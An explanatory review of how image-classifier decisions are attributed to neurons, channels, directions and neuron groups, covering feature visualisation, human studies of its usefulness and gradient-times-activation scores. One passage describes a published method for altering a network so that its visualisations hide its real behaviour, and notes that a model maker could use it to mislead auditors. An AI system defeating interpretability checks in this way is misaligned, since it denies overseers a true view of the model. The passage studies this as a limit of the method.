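# Attributing a neural network's decision to neurons, channels or groups of neurons: feature visualisation, matrix factorisation and circuits

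## What are the parts of a layer to which a decision can be attributed?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled photographs sets a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns pixels into scores. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, no line of code explains why it labels a particular photograph "Labrador retriever". An explanation has to attribute the label to some of the numbers that the network computed between the pixels and the scores.

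An *attribution* is a score for how much a part of the network contributed to an output, and a *unit* is a part that can receive such a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a fairly strict definition that requires a unit to yield a single number for each input, but this still allows a very wide choice of units. Many researchers also assign attributions to whole blocks of numbers.

Much of the vocabulary for choosing which parts of a layer to attribute a decision to comes from two articles in the online journal Distill. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that altered photographs to exaggerate whatever a whole layer of a network already responded to. The 2017 article applied the technique to smaller parts, adjusting an image until one chosen unit responds strongly. The resulting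 picture gives a clue to what the unit detects. In a Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained that these pictures did not show how the detectors connect to what the network does in practice.

Their post announced a longer Distill article with the same title, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Schubert, Katherine Ye and Mordvintsev. The article combines the pictures with attribution scores and a way of grouping units, in interactive diagrams that a person can take in. One example is about why the network, given a photograph of a puppy beside a kitten, favours "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Olah and his colleagues called these diagrams speculative. They chose their network, GoogLeNet, because "its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful", so their examples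 show the approach under favourable conditions.

### From the photograph to the label

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a network that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and returns scores for 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. It has 22 layers with trained weights. A *layer* is one stage of the computation, which takes the numbers from the stage before and computes new ones.

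Each of those new numbers is an *activation*. To compute one, the network takes numbers from a small window of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") then changes any negative total to zero, so the activations in GoogLeNet's hidden layers are never negative. A set of weights detects curved edges if the total is high when the window contains a curved edge and low otherwise. Later layers build on earlier ones in the same way to detect textures, and then things like ears and snouts.

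The last layer puts out 1,000 *logits*, one raw score per class. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If ℓ_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The probability of "Labrador retriever" therefore depends on every other class too. Take a made-up case with only two classes, where Labrador has a logit of 9 and beagle a logit of 8. Labrador gets a probability of 73 percent. Lower the beagle logit to 7 and Labrador rises to 88 percent, though nothing about the evidence for Labradors has changed. *Feature Visualization* describes logits as the evidence for each class for roughly this reason, and explanations of a decision usually aim at a logit, or at the difference between two of them.

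The *gradient* of the Labrador logit with respect to an activation, written ∂ℓ/∂a, is the change in the logit divided by a tiny change in that activation, when the rest of its layer is kept fixed and the later layers are run again. If the gradient is 0.2, raising the activation from 3.0 to 3.1 adds about 0.02 to the logit. This holds only for small changes, because a larger one may push some later total above or below zero and so switch a detector on or off. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients of one logit with respect to all the activations, so there is no need to change them one at a time.

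### The activation cube

GoogLeNet applies each detector with the same weights at every position in the image, so a layer's output is a three-dimensional block of numbers, with axes for height, width and detector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats this block as a cube of activations, and most of the units that people attribute decisions to come from dividing it in different ways.

For example, the layer that the Distill articles label mixed4d is the output of a module about two thirds of the way through GoogLeNet. According to Szegedy and colleagues' table of layers, it has 14 by 14 positions and 528 detectors, which come from four parallel branches with 112, 288, 64 and 64 detectors each. Each detector has one activation at every position. Neighbouring positions correspond to places 16 pixels apart in the photograph, though each activation depends on an area wider than 16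 pixels.

A *channel* is one sheet of the stack, containing one detector's activations at every position. If the detector responds to floppy ears, the sheet shows roughly where floppy ears appear in the photograph. A *spatial position* is one place in the image, with the activations of all 528 detectors there. A *neuron* is one detector at one position, or one square on one sheet, and its activation is a single number. The *whole layer* is the entire stack. In the notation of *Feature Visualization*, where x and y give the position, z gives the channel and a colon means "all", a neuron is layer[x, y, z] and a channel is layer[:, :, z]. A position is then layer[x, y, :].

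Each of these ways of dividing a layer has a drawback. Attributing the decision to positions shows where in the image the important evidence was, but detectors for ears, snouts and fur are all active at the position over the puppy's head, and a single score lumps them together. Attributing it to channels separates ears from fur but loses their location. Attributing it to neurons keeps both kinds of information, but mixed4d has 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 neurons, far more than anyone will read through.

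Even when divided into channels rather than neurons, a whole network has too many parts to be manageable. GoogLeNet's nine modules together have about 5,500 channels (and 1.2 million neurons). According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, showing each channel with its positive and negative pictures and a few example photographs would take more than 50,000 images.

Attributing a decision to a whole layer is correct but explains nothing. GoogLeNet's modules form a single chain, so everything the photograph contributes to the label passes through mixed4d, and the layer as a whole gets all the credit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers use, recommends whole layers mainly as a starting point for finer-grained work.

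### Units that cut across the slices

A network may spread one idea over several channels. It might represent "floppy ear" partly in channel 12 and partly in channel 300, with each channel also helping to represent other things. Attributing a decision to such an idea requires a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the channels or neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times channel 12 plus 0.8 times channel 300.

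The geometrical name comes from treating the 528 activations at one position as the coordinates of a point in 528-dimensional space. A single channel is the direction along one axis, and mixtures of channels point somewhere between the axes. Some mixtures make sense to a human viewer. *Feature Visualization* gives an example in which adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. But the paper also admits that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

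That problem remains, and it is the main drawback of using directions. A researcher can go through 528 channels one by one, but not the roughly 10^159 sets they form or the infinite number of directions. Mueller and colleagues add that the weights in the combination are not part of the original network. Finding them takes an additional tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to express a layer's activations using a few directions from a long learned list), and the tool can introduce errors. But if a network stores information in mixtures, studying it one neuron at a time will not be illuminating, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026).

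A *neuron group* cuts across the cube by both position and channel, joining a pattern of places in the photograph to a pattern of channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds these groups by matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activations as a sum of a few simple patterns. In the puppy photograph, we might hope for one group that covers the ears and another that covers the snout. The authors compute new groups for every image and do not expect the groups from one photograph to be useful for another.

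For mixed4d and a single photograph, the options compare as follows.

| Unit | What it contains | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | All 103,488 activations | 1 |
| Spatial position | 528 activations, one per channel | 196 |
| Channel | 196 activations, one per position | 528 |
| Neuron | 1 activation | 103,488 |
| Direction | A weighted combination of channels or neurons | Unlimited |
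| Neuron group | A pattern of positions joined to a pattern of channels | As many as the researcher asks for |

### What papers mean by "neuron"

Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. A caption in *Feature Visualization* identifies a neuron as "layer mixed4a, unit 11", which gives no position and so refers to a channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a later OpenAI article about the connections between units, also calls channels neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), the "neurons" are channels of two other image networks. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single entry in a layer's list of outputs.

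For image networks, "neuron" below always means one cell of the cube and "channel" always means a whole channel, even where the cited paper uses different terms.

Calling a whole channel a "neuron" causes little confusion when we describe what it detects. All 196 neurons in the floppy-ear channel share the same weights, so they all detect floppy ears, each in its own patch of the photograph. The usage is more confusing when we attribute a decision, because only the few neurons whose patches contain an ear are likely to have contributed much to the label. "The floppy-ear neuron mattered" could refer to one of those neurons or to the entire channel.

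The term "feature" may be even more ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's list, and a node in a circuit (a set of connected units that together account for some behaviour). Below, "learned feature" means an entry in a sparse autoencoder's list.

### What a unit responds to, and how much it mattered

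After choosing a unit, one still has to find out what it responds to and, separately, how much it mattered to the particular output. Without knowing what the unit responds to, one can only report that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which, as Olah and Satyanarayan remark, does not help even an expert.

What a channel responds to and how much it affects the decision are separate questions. A channel may respond strongly to the grass behind the puppy but have a gradient of zero for the Labrador logit, so that a small change in the channel would not change the score, while another may have a large effect on the logit even though its picture shows nothing a person can name. *Feature Visualization* treats the two questions as separate threads of research, feature visualisation for the first and attribution for the second. Colin and colleagues make a related complaint about the older heatmaps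 that mark the most influential pixels, which is that they show where the evidence was in the image but often leave people guessing what it was.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents a small grammar for describing explanations. A layer is the *substrate* on which an explanation is shown. The researcher divides it into *atoms*, which may be neurons, positions, channels or groups. The explanation shows the atoms' *content*, either activations or attribution scores, in a form such as a picture or a heatmap. Operations such as filtering reduce how much the reader sees.

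In this grammar, the diagram for the puppy and kitten has mixed4d as its substrate and channels as its atoms. A picture shows what each channel responds to, and attribution scores select the channels that matter for the two competing labels. Hovering over a channel brings up a heatmap of its activations on the photograph, which restores some of the lost information about position. An ordinary pixel heatmap also fits the grammar, with the input image as substrate, pixels as atoms and attribution as content. The substrate does not have to be a layer. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests using the training photographs, which could show which of them did most to make the floppy-ear detectors respond.

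The grammar cannot guarantee that an explanation built with it is correct. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", which introduced the grammar, itself questions whether a unit keeps the same meaning from one image to the next and whether any existing attribution method is trustworthy.

### Layers in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a logit for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers are rather different from GoogLeNet's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of these layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it twice. First, an attention block brings in information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward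 block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. It expands the token's list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and combines the results into a list of the original length.

An *MLP neuron* is one entry of the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function and before the mixing. The function acts on each entry separately, which is some reason to treat individual entries as natural units. That reason does not apply after the mixing, and Arora and colleagues suspect this is why the MLP's outputs make poorer units than its internal activations.

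In a language model, the activations of an MLP layer form a table instead of a cube, with a row for each token and a column for each MLP neuron. A column corresponds to a channel in GoogLeNet, and a single cell corresponds to a neuron in an image network. Arora and colleagues treat each cell as a unit, so the same MLP neuron at two different tokens counts as two units.

Attention blocks contain another kind of unit, the *attention head*, which carries information from some tokens to others and has no counterpart in GoogLeNet. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so researchers can easily test them all. But a head outputs a list of numbers rather than the single number a neuron outputs, and Mueller and colleagues report that nearly every head has several unrelated functions. They also note that when researchers switch a head off, other heads sometimes compensate, which can hide the fact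 that it contributed to the output.

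## How does feature visualisation show what a unit responds to, and how reliable is it?

In feature visualisation, a program searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, starting from random noise.

### The search

The program runs the noise through the network, reads off the unit's response, and computes the gradient of that response with respect to every pixel. This is the same backward pass that gives gradients for activations, continued down to the input. The program then moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats the cycle with the new image. The network's weights stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

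x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The search finds only a local maximum, meaning an image that no small change would improve, so a run from different noise may end in a different picture.

Changing f gives pictures for different parts of the network. *Feature Visualization* lists five choices.

| Picture of | Number to maximise |
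|---|---|
| A neuron | layer[x, y, z], a single activation |
| A channel | layer[:, :, z], the detector's activations at all positions taken together |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]², the squares of all the activations |
| A class, by its logit | ℓ_k, the score before softmax |
| A class, by its probability | p_k, the score after softmax |

Most of the pictures in that article are of channels. For pictures of a class, Olah and his co-authors got better images by optimising logits than by optimising probabilities. The usual explanation is that optimisation can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes. For example, it can make "Labrador" more probable by removing every trace of beagle, without adding anything that looks like a Labrador. Another possible explanation in the article is that softmax is hard to optimise through, but a standard mathematical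 trick for easing that difficulty did not seem to help, which is weak evidence against this idea.

It is much simpler to search the training photographs for those that activate a unit most than to optimise a picture. The article's main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a response from what accompanies the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a channel detects. An optimised picture should contain only the one that the channel detects.

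### Getting rid of the noise

The search described above mostly fails, producing an image full of fine, meaningless speckle that strongly activates the unit. These images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give a wrong answer. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. In the backward pass, these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the search adds that pattern to the image at every step. The paper acknowledges that the rest of the problem is not fully understood.

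All the remedies push the search towards more natural images. A *frequency penalty* lowers the objective when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, or blurs the image slightly after each step. This suppresses speckle but also real edges, which are fine detail too.

*Transformation robustness* shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each optimisation step. Speckle that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops doing so after a small shift, but a picture of an ear still activates it.

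A *learned prior* restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) avoids such priors because a face in the picture might reflect only what the generator had learned about faces.

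The article's own main contribution was to change how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with coarse waves for broad shapes and fine waves for edges and grain. The program adjusts the strength and position of these waves (the image's Fourier transform) instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. For colour, it similarly adjusts mixtures of red, green and blue that vary independently in the training photographs. In principle this leaves the peaks where they were, but it changes which direction is steepest, so the search changes broad shapes faster and speckle more slowly. The article does not establish whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

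The full procedure ran for 2,560 steps. Before each step, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. So the final image depends on many of the researcher's choices as well as on the unit.

### More than one picture per unit

A single optimised image can mislead even when it is clean. The image for channel 143 of layer mixed4a, for example, looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. To check whether the channel also responds to other things, researchers can optimise several images at once, with an added term in the objective that favours differences between them.

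*Feature Visualization* measures the difference with a table G for each image, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j is active in the same places:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j].

The *diversity term* compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖),

where vec writes a table out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists and is close to 1 when two images have much the same textures. The program maximises C together with the unit's response, so it has to find images that activate the unit in different ways.

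For channel 143, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, but they all showed fur. The training photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. A channel in a later layer, mixed5a, responded to several kinds of ball.

The pictures for channel 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The channel is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If an explanation attributes the label "tiger cat" to channel 55 and illustrates the channel with only the cat picture, readers can't tell from it that a car could also have activated the channel.

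Because the diversity term pushes images to differ from one another, it can add unrelated things to them, such as eyes. It also did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls, and it provides no way to tell when to stop looking for further meanings.

### Semantic dictionaries

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the pictures to make a layer's activations readable. At the position over the puppy's ear, mixed4d outputs 528 numbers. A *semantic dictionary* pairs each number with the picture of its channel and sorts the pairs by the size of the number. The reader sees a floppy ear, then perhaps a snout and some fur, instead of a list of channel numbers. The same can be done for every position in the photograph and for several layers, or for directions instead of channels.

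"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures instead of words to show what a unit detects, because a word loses detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several detectors that would all be labelled "floppy ear", though they appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Some channels may also detect things for which no language has a word.

A feature visualisation always shows the image that activates a channel most strongly, but a semantic dictionary may pair that image with an activation that is only a small fraction of the maximum. This pairing is informative only if a weak response means a weaker version of the same thing, and with a channel like number 55, a weak response could mean something else entirely.

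### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

A person who knows what a channel responds to should be able to say which of two photographs will activate it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet. They showed participants some reference images that activate a channel very strongly and some that activate it very weakly. Depending on the condition, these were either optimised images made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one that activates it strongly, a task on which guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

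Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimised pictures, so these pictures do carry information, but 92 percent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and, on average, almost four seconds faster.

In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72 percent with optimised pictures and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to about 64 and 73 percent. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Using channels that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret did not help much either, so the problem is not that published examples are unusually good.

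One objection is that the test favoured photographs, since participants matched photographs to photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks handle natural images. That is reasonable, but it does not address the main argument for optimisation. Any two photographs differ in many ways at once, so a participant can choose correctly by using a feature that merely accompanies what causes the unit to respond.

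Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and placed a square patch on each, one where it lowers the activation most and the other where it lowers it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activates the channel more. If the channel detects eyes and the photograph shows a dog, for example, they would have to know that the channel responds to the eyes and not to the rest of the dog. Optimised pictures should have their greatest advantage in this task.

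The team compared five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised pictures | about 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised pictures | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Participants did better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the gain was small and no kind helped more than the others. A simple rule that ignores the channel, choosing the copy whose patch hides less of the main object, was right 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

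The scores were low partly because the task was hard. For some photographs the two copies activated the channel almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size is also an imprecise way to cover an eye. But all the conditions shared these difficulties, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that optimised pictures isolate causes better than photographs do.

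In this task, people did no better with the mixed set than with either kind of image alone, although showing both together is common advice. Using both still makes sense when exploring a network, because one kind of image can correct a guess based on the other, as the photographs did for the dog-fur channel. The experiment measured how well people predict the effect of a patch, which is a different skill from coming up with the right hypothesis.

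### Pictures unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour

In these experiments the pictures were at least related to what the channel does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures can be unrelated to it. They altered a network so that its pictures changed completely while its behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

Their first method exploits the fact that an optimised image never looks like a photograph, from the initial noise to the finished picture. Suppose that unit F in the last layer responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the search. They then added three units:

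B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, which pushes B below zero and switches it off, so A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is off and A copies the doughnut unit. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, even though A responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, replacing every class's visualisation with that of another class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because E was right 99.5 percent of the time. They could also make a unit's visualisation show an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa.

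A second method needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range. In one layer of ResNet-50, a deeper image network, this made the optimised pictures for all 512 units almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor. But most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with, so for them it matters more whether an ordinary network also processes feature visualisations differently from photographs.

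To check this, Geirhos and colleagues generated visualisations for the classes of an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared the activations they produced with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored roughly 0 against photographs of their own class, which means a cat visualisation was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

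Some of this gap is harmless, since a visualisation can have unusual colours or edges and still show a cat. But the gap extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a visualisation of a cat and a photograph of one should have much in common. The check covered only visualisations of classes, so visualisations of channels in the middle of the network, which semantic dictionaries rely on, might do better or worse.

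The paper also proves a limit on how well these images can predict a unit's behaviour. Suppose someone knows the images that activate a unit most and least, along with those two activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict the unit's activation for a new image. If they guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, they will be off by at most half the range. No other way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same two images and very different behaviour in between.

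This result concerns what can be guaranteed for every function a network could compute, including very odd ones. Training may produce mostly well-behaved units, and participants in Borowski's experiments did predict activations better than chance from pictures alone. But a picture cannot show whether a particular unit is well-behaved. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also recommend adding photographs, but warn that a model's maker can manipulate those too.

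### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

One response has been to improve the pictures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) observed that the 2017 recipe fails on newer, deeper networks, however many random transformations are added. They found that its pictures for a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) had far more energy in fine, high-frequency patterns than real photographs have.

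Their method, MACO, makes that impossible. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. If r stands for all the magnitudes and φ for all the phases, the image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. MACO fixes r at its average over natural photographs and lets the search change only φ. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still draw a recognisable object, but it cannot add extra speckle. Random cropping and a little added noise replace the ten transformations that the team used for the older recipe.

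Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the covered-patch task, using class units from three networks. People who saw MACO's pictures chose correctly more often than people who saw pictures from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. The study had no group that saw photographs, so it did not test whether MACO's pictures help as much as photographs do.

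A realistic picture can still misrepresent what the network responds to, because a method that only makes natural-looking images may hide an unnatural pattern the network relies on. In the paper's experiments, pictures made without the cropping and noise activated the class more than twice as strongly but looked less like real images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising the response. It collects photographs of a class, or patches of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit, and records how the activations in several layers are distributed. It then searches for an image with similar distributions. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the image for a beak detector does not include the grass behind a bird.

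The VITAL paper compared feature visualisation methods by giving each class picture back to the network it came from. ResNet-50 recognised 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures, 29 percent of MACO's and 21 percent of those from the 2017 recipe. The two low figures are surprising because the pictures were made to raise the logit of the class being tested. The MACO figure is also hard to reconcile with the MACO paper, in which other networks recognised 82 to 97 percent of the MACO pictures made from a similar network. The two papers used different versions of the network and different image sizes, and such details evidently affect the results a great deal.

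In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got higher ratings, and participants' descriptions of them came closer to the correct class. In one part of the study, participants judged how well the picture of a hidden unit matches photographs that activate it, which favours a method designed to imitate such photographs. Because VITAL relies on photographs, it also loses some of the independence that was the original reason for optimising. Its relevance scores are meant to restore that independence.

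In vision transformers, a learned feature in an early layer may be active in a single small patch of a photograph, so the viewer learns very little from the whole photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows only the patches. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) add in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of top examples can be unstable, because a slightly different cut-off may bring in other photographs and suggest another meaning.

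Their alternative treats photographs and optimised pictures as two ends of one scale. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the unit's activation, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)).

When β is 0, the formula gives ordinary natural images, whatever the unit. As β grows, the samples activate the unit more strongly and become less typical. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for any given average activation, the samples' distribution is as close as possible to that of natural images, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Sampling requires a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to supply p(x), so, as with other learned priors, some of what appears in the picture may come from the generator.

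### Tests and uses since 2025

Researchers rarely know in advance what a unit's picture should show, but Bladon and Bent found a case where the answer is known from neuroscience. They made pictures for seven regions of the visual system using TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity across the human brain from the activations of a video network.

Some of the pictures were as expected. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, had eyes, noses and mouths. Those for an area that responds to motion had streaks, even though the search could only produce still images. But those for a region that responds to scenes and buildings had only patterns of straight lines, and someone who didn't already know what the region responds to would hardly have guessed it from them. The best face picture also raised the face area's predicted activity to 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph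 of a face. So the picture that activates a unit most may be a poor guide to what normally activates it.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses feature visualisation to explain single decisions. Its system, TEXTER, scores how much each entry in a layer's output contributed to the predicted label, then uses MACO to make one picture that activates the top six. A model trained on images and captions then finds the phrases that best match the picture. For a photograph of a cat on cushions, TEXTER gave the explanation "whisker spots", while an earlier method that worked from the whole image gave "cushions".

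Yamauchi and colleagues checked the pictures by feeding them back to the classifier. With ResNet-50, 92 percent received the same label as the original photograph, compared with only 11 percent with a vision transformer. The transformer's figure rose to 99 percent when the team used the learned features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own units. The pictures were made the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of unit.

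## How is a decision attributed to positions, channels and neurons?

To find out whether a floppy-ear channel affected the label "Labrador retriever", we would like to know how much lower the Labrador logit would be if the channel had detected nothing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates this from each neuron's activation and gradient.

### Gradient times activation

Cut the network at one layer, and let f stand for everything after the cut. It takes the layer's activations a_1, a_2, … and returns a single logit. If each activation changes by a small amount δ_i, the gradients predict the new logit:

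f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + Σ_i δ_i · ∂f/∂a_i.

Switching off neuron i means changing its activation by −a_i and leaving the others alone. The formula then predicts that the logit will fall by

A_i = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i,

which is the neuron's *gradient times activation*. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 2. A negative score means that the neuron lowered the logit. A neuron with an activation of zero always scores zero, even if its inactivity mattered, as when the absence of pointed ears helps to rule out "tiger cat".

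The score takes little compute, but it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the current activation stays the same down to zero. Olah and his co-authors did not present it as the best method, and wrote that their diagrams would work with almost any other.

### Adding up the neurons in a slice

The same formula covers switching off several neurons at once. For any set S of neurons in the layer, the predicted fall in the logit is the sum of their scores:

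A_S = Σ_{i in S} a_i · ∂f/∂a_i.

A position's score is therefore the sum over all channels at that position, and a channel's score is the sum over all its positions. In a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, the scores of a whole layer add up to the logit, apart from the contribution of the later layers' biases. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point this out for pixels in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, and it also holds for any layer after the input.

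The table shows a made-up layer with two positions and three channels, which detect ears, fur and grass. One position lies over the puppy's head and the other over the kitten, which is sitting in the grass. Each cell contains an activation multiplied by the gradient of the Labrador logit with respect to that activation.

| Position | Ear | Fur | Grass | Position's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 × (−0.2) = 0 | 3 |
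| Kitten in grass | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 5 × (−0.2) = −1 | −2 |
| Channel's score | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The fur channel is equally active in both places, but its gradient has opposite signs. This can happen in a real network because fur beside a floppy ear may feed a later detector for dog heads, while fur beside a pointed ear feeds one for cats.

The position scores show that the puppy's head supported "Labrador retriever" and the kitten counted against it. They do not show that the ear contributed twice as much as the fur on the puppy's head, or that the grass lowered the logit as much as the kitten's fur did. The channel scores separate ears from grass, but they give fur a score of zero because it added 1 to the logit in one place and subtracted 1 in the other. Setting the whole fur channel to zero would indeed leave the logit unchanged, but the score is a poor guide to whether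 the network used fur.

Hovering over the fur channel in a Distill diagram brings up a heatmap of its activations, which are 2 in both places, so the cancellation would not be visible. A heatmap of the channel's attribution scores would show it.

Olah and his co-authors call both kinds of sum "extremely lossy". Listing every neuron loses nothing, but it takes 103,488 numbers in mixed4d, compared with six in the made-up layer. Listing only the neurons with the largest scores can miss a lot, because small scores add up. A thousand neurons that each contribute 0.01 matter as much as a single neuron that contributes 10. Even for channels, Olah and his co-authors estimate that a person would need hours to go through all those with a slight effect on the output. They therefore group neurons by matrix factorisation and score the groups with the same formula.

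### Pixel maps and maps over hidden layers

The usual way to display attribution is a *saliency map*, a heatmap over the pixels of the photograph. Olah and his co-authors object to using pixels as the unit because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value can change with brightness or contrast while the photograph still shows the same thing, and a single pixel has little to do with an idea such as "Labrador retriever". A saliency map also usually covers one class at a time. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that when people used such maps to understand a model, the maps helped them spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

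The Distill article draws its maps over the positions of a hidden layer instead. For each position, it computes the attribution to all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into a colour, so that positions supporting similar classes get similar colours. Hovering over a position lists the classes it supports most. A semantic dictionary shows what the layer detects at each position, so a reader can ask whether the floppy ear mattered rather than whether a brown pixel did. The reader can also follow attribution from one hidden layer to another.

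*Class activation mapping* (CAM) is an older method that also scores the positions of a hidden layer, and in GoogLeNet it amounts to almost the same calculation. GoogLeNet averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over 49 positions, multiplies the average by a weight w_k for the class, and adds up the results. The gradient of every neuron in channel k is therefore w_k/49, whatever its position, and a position's gradient times activation is

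(1/49) · Σ_k w_k · a_k.

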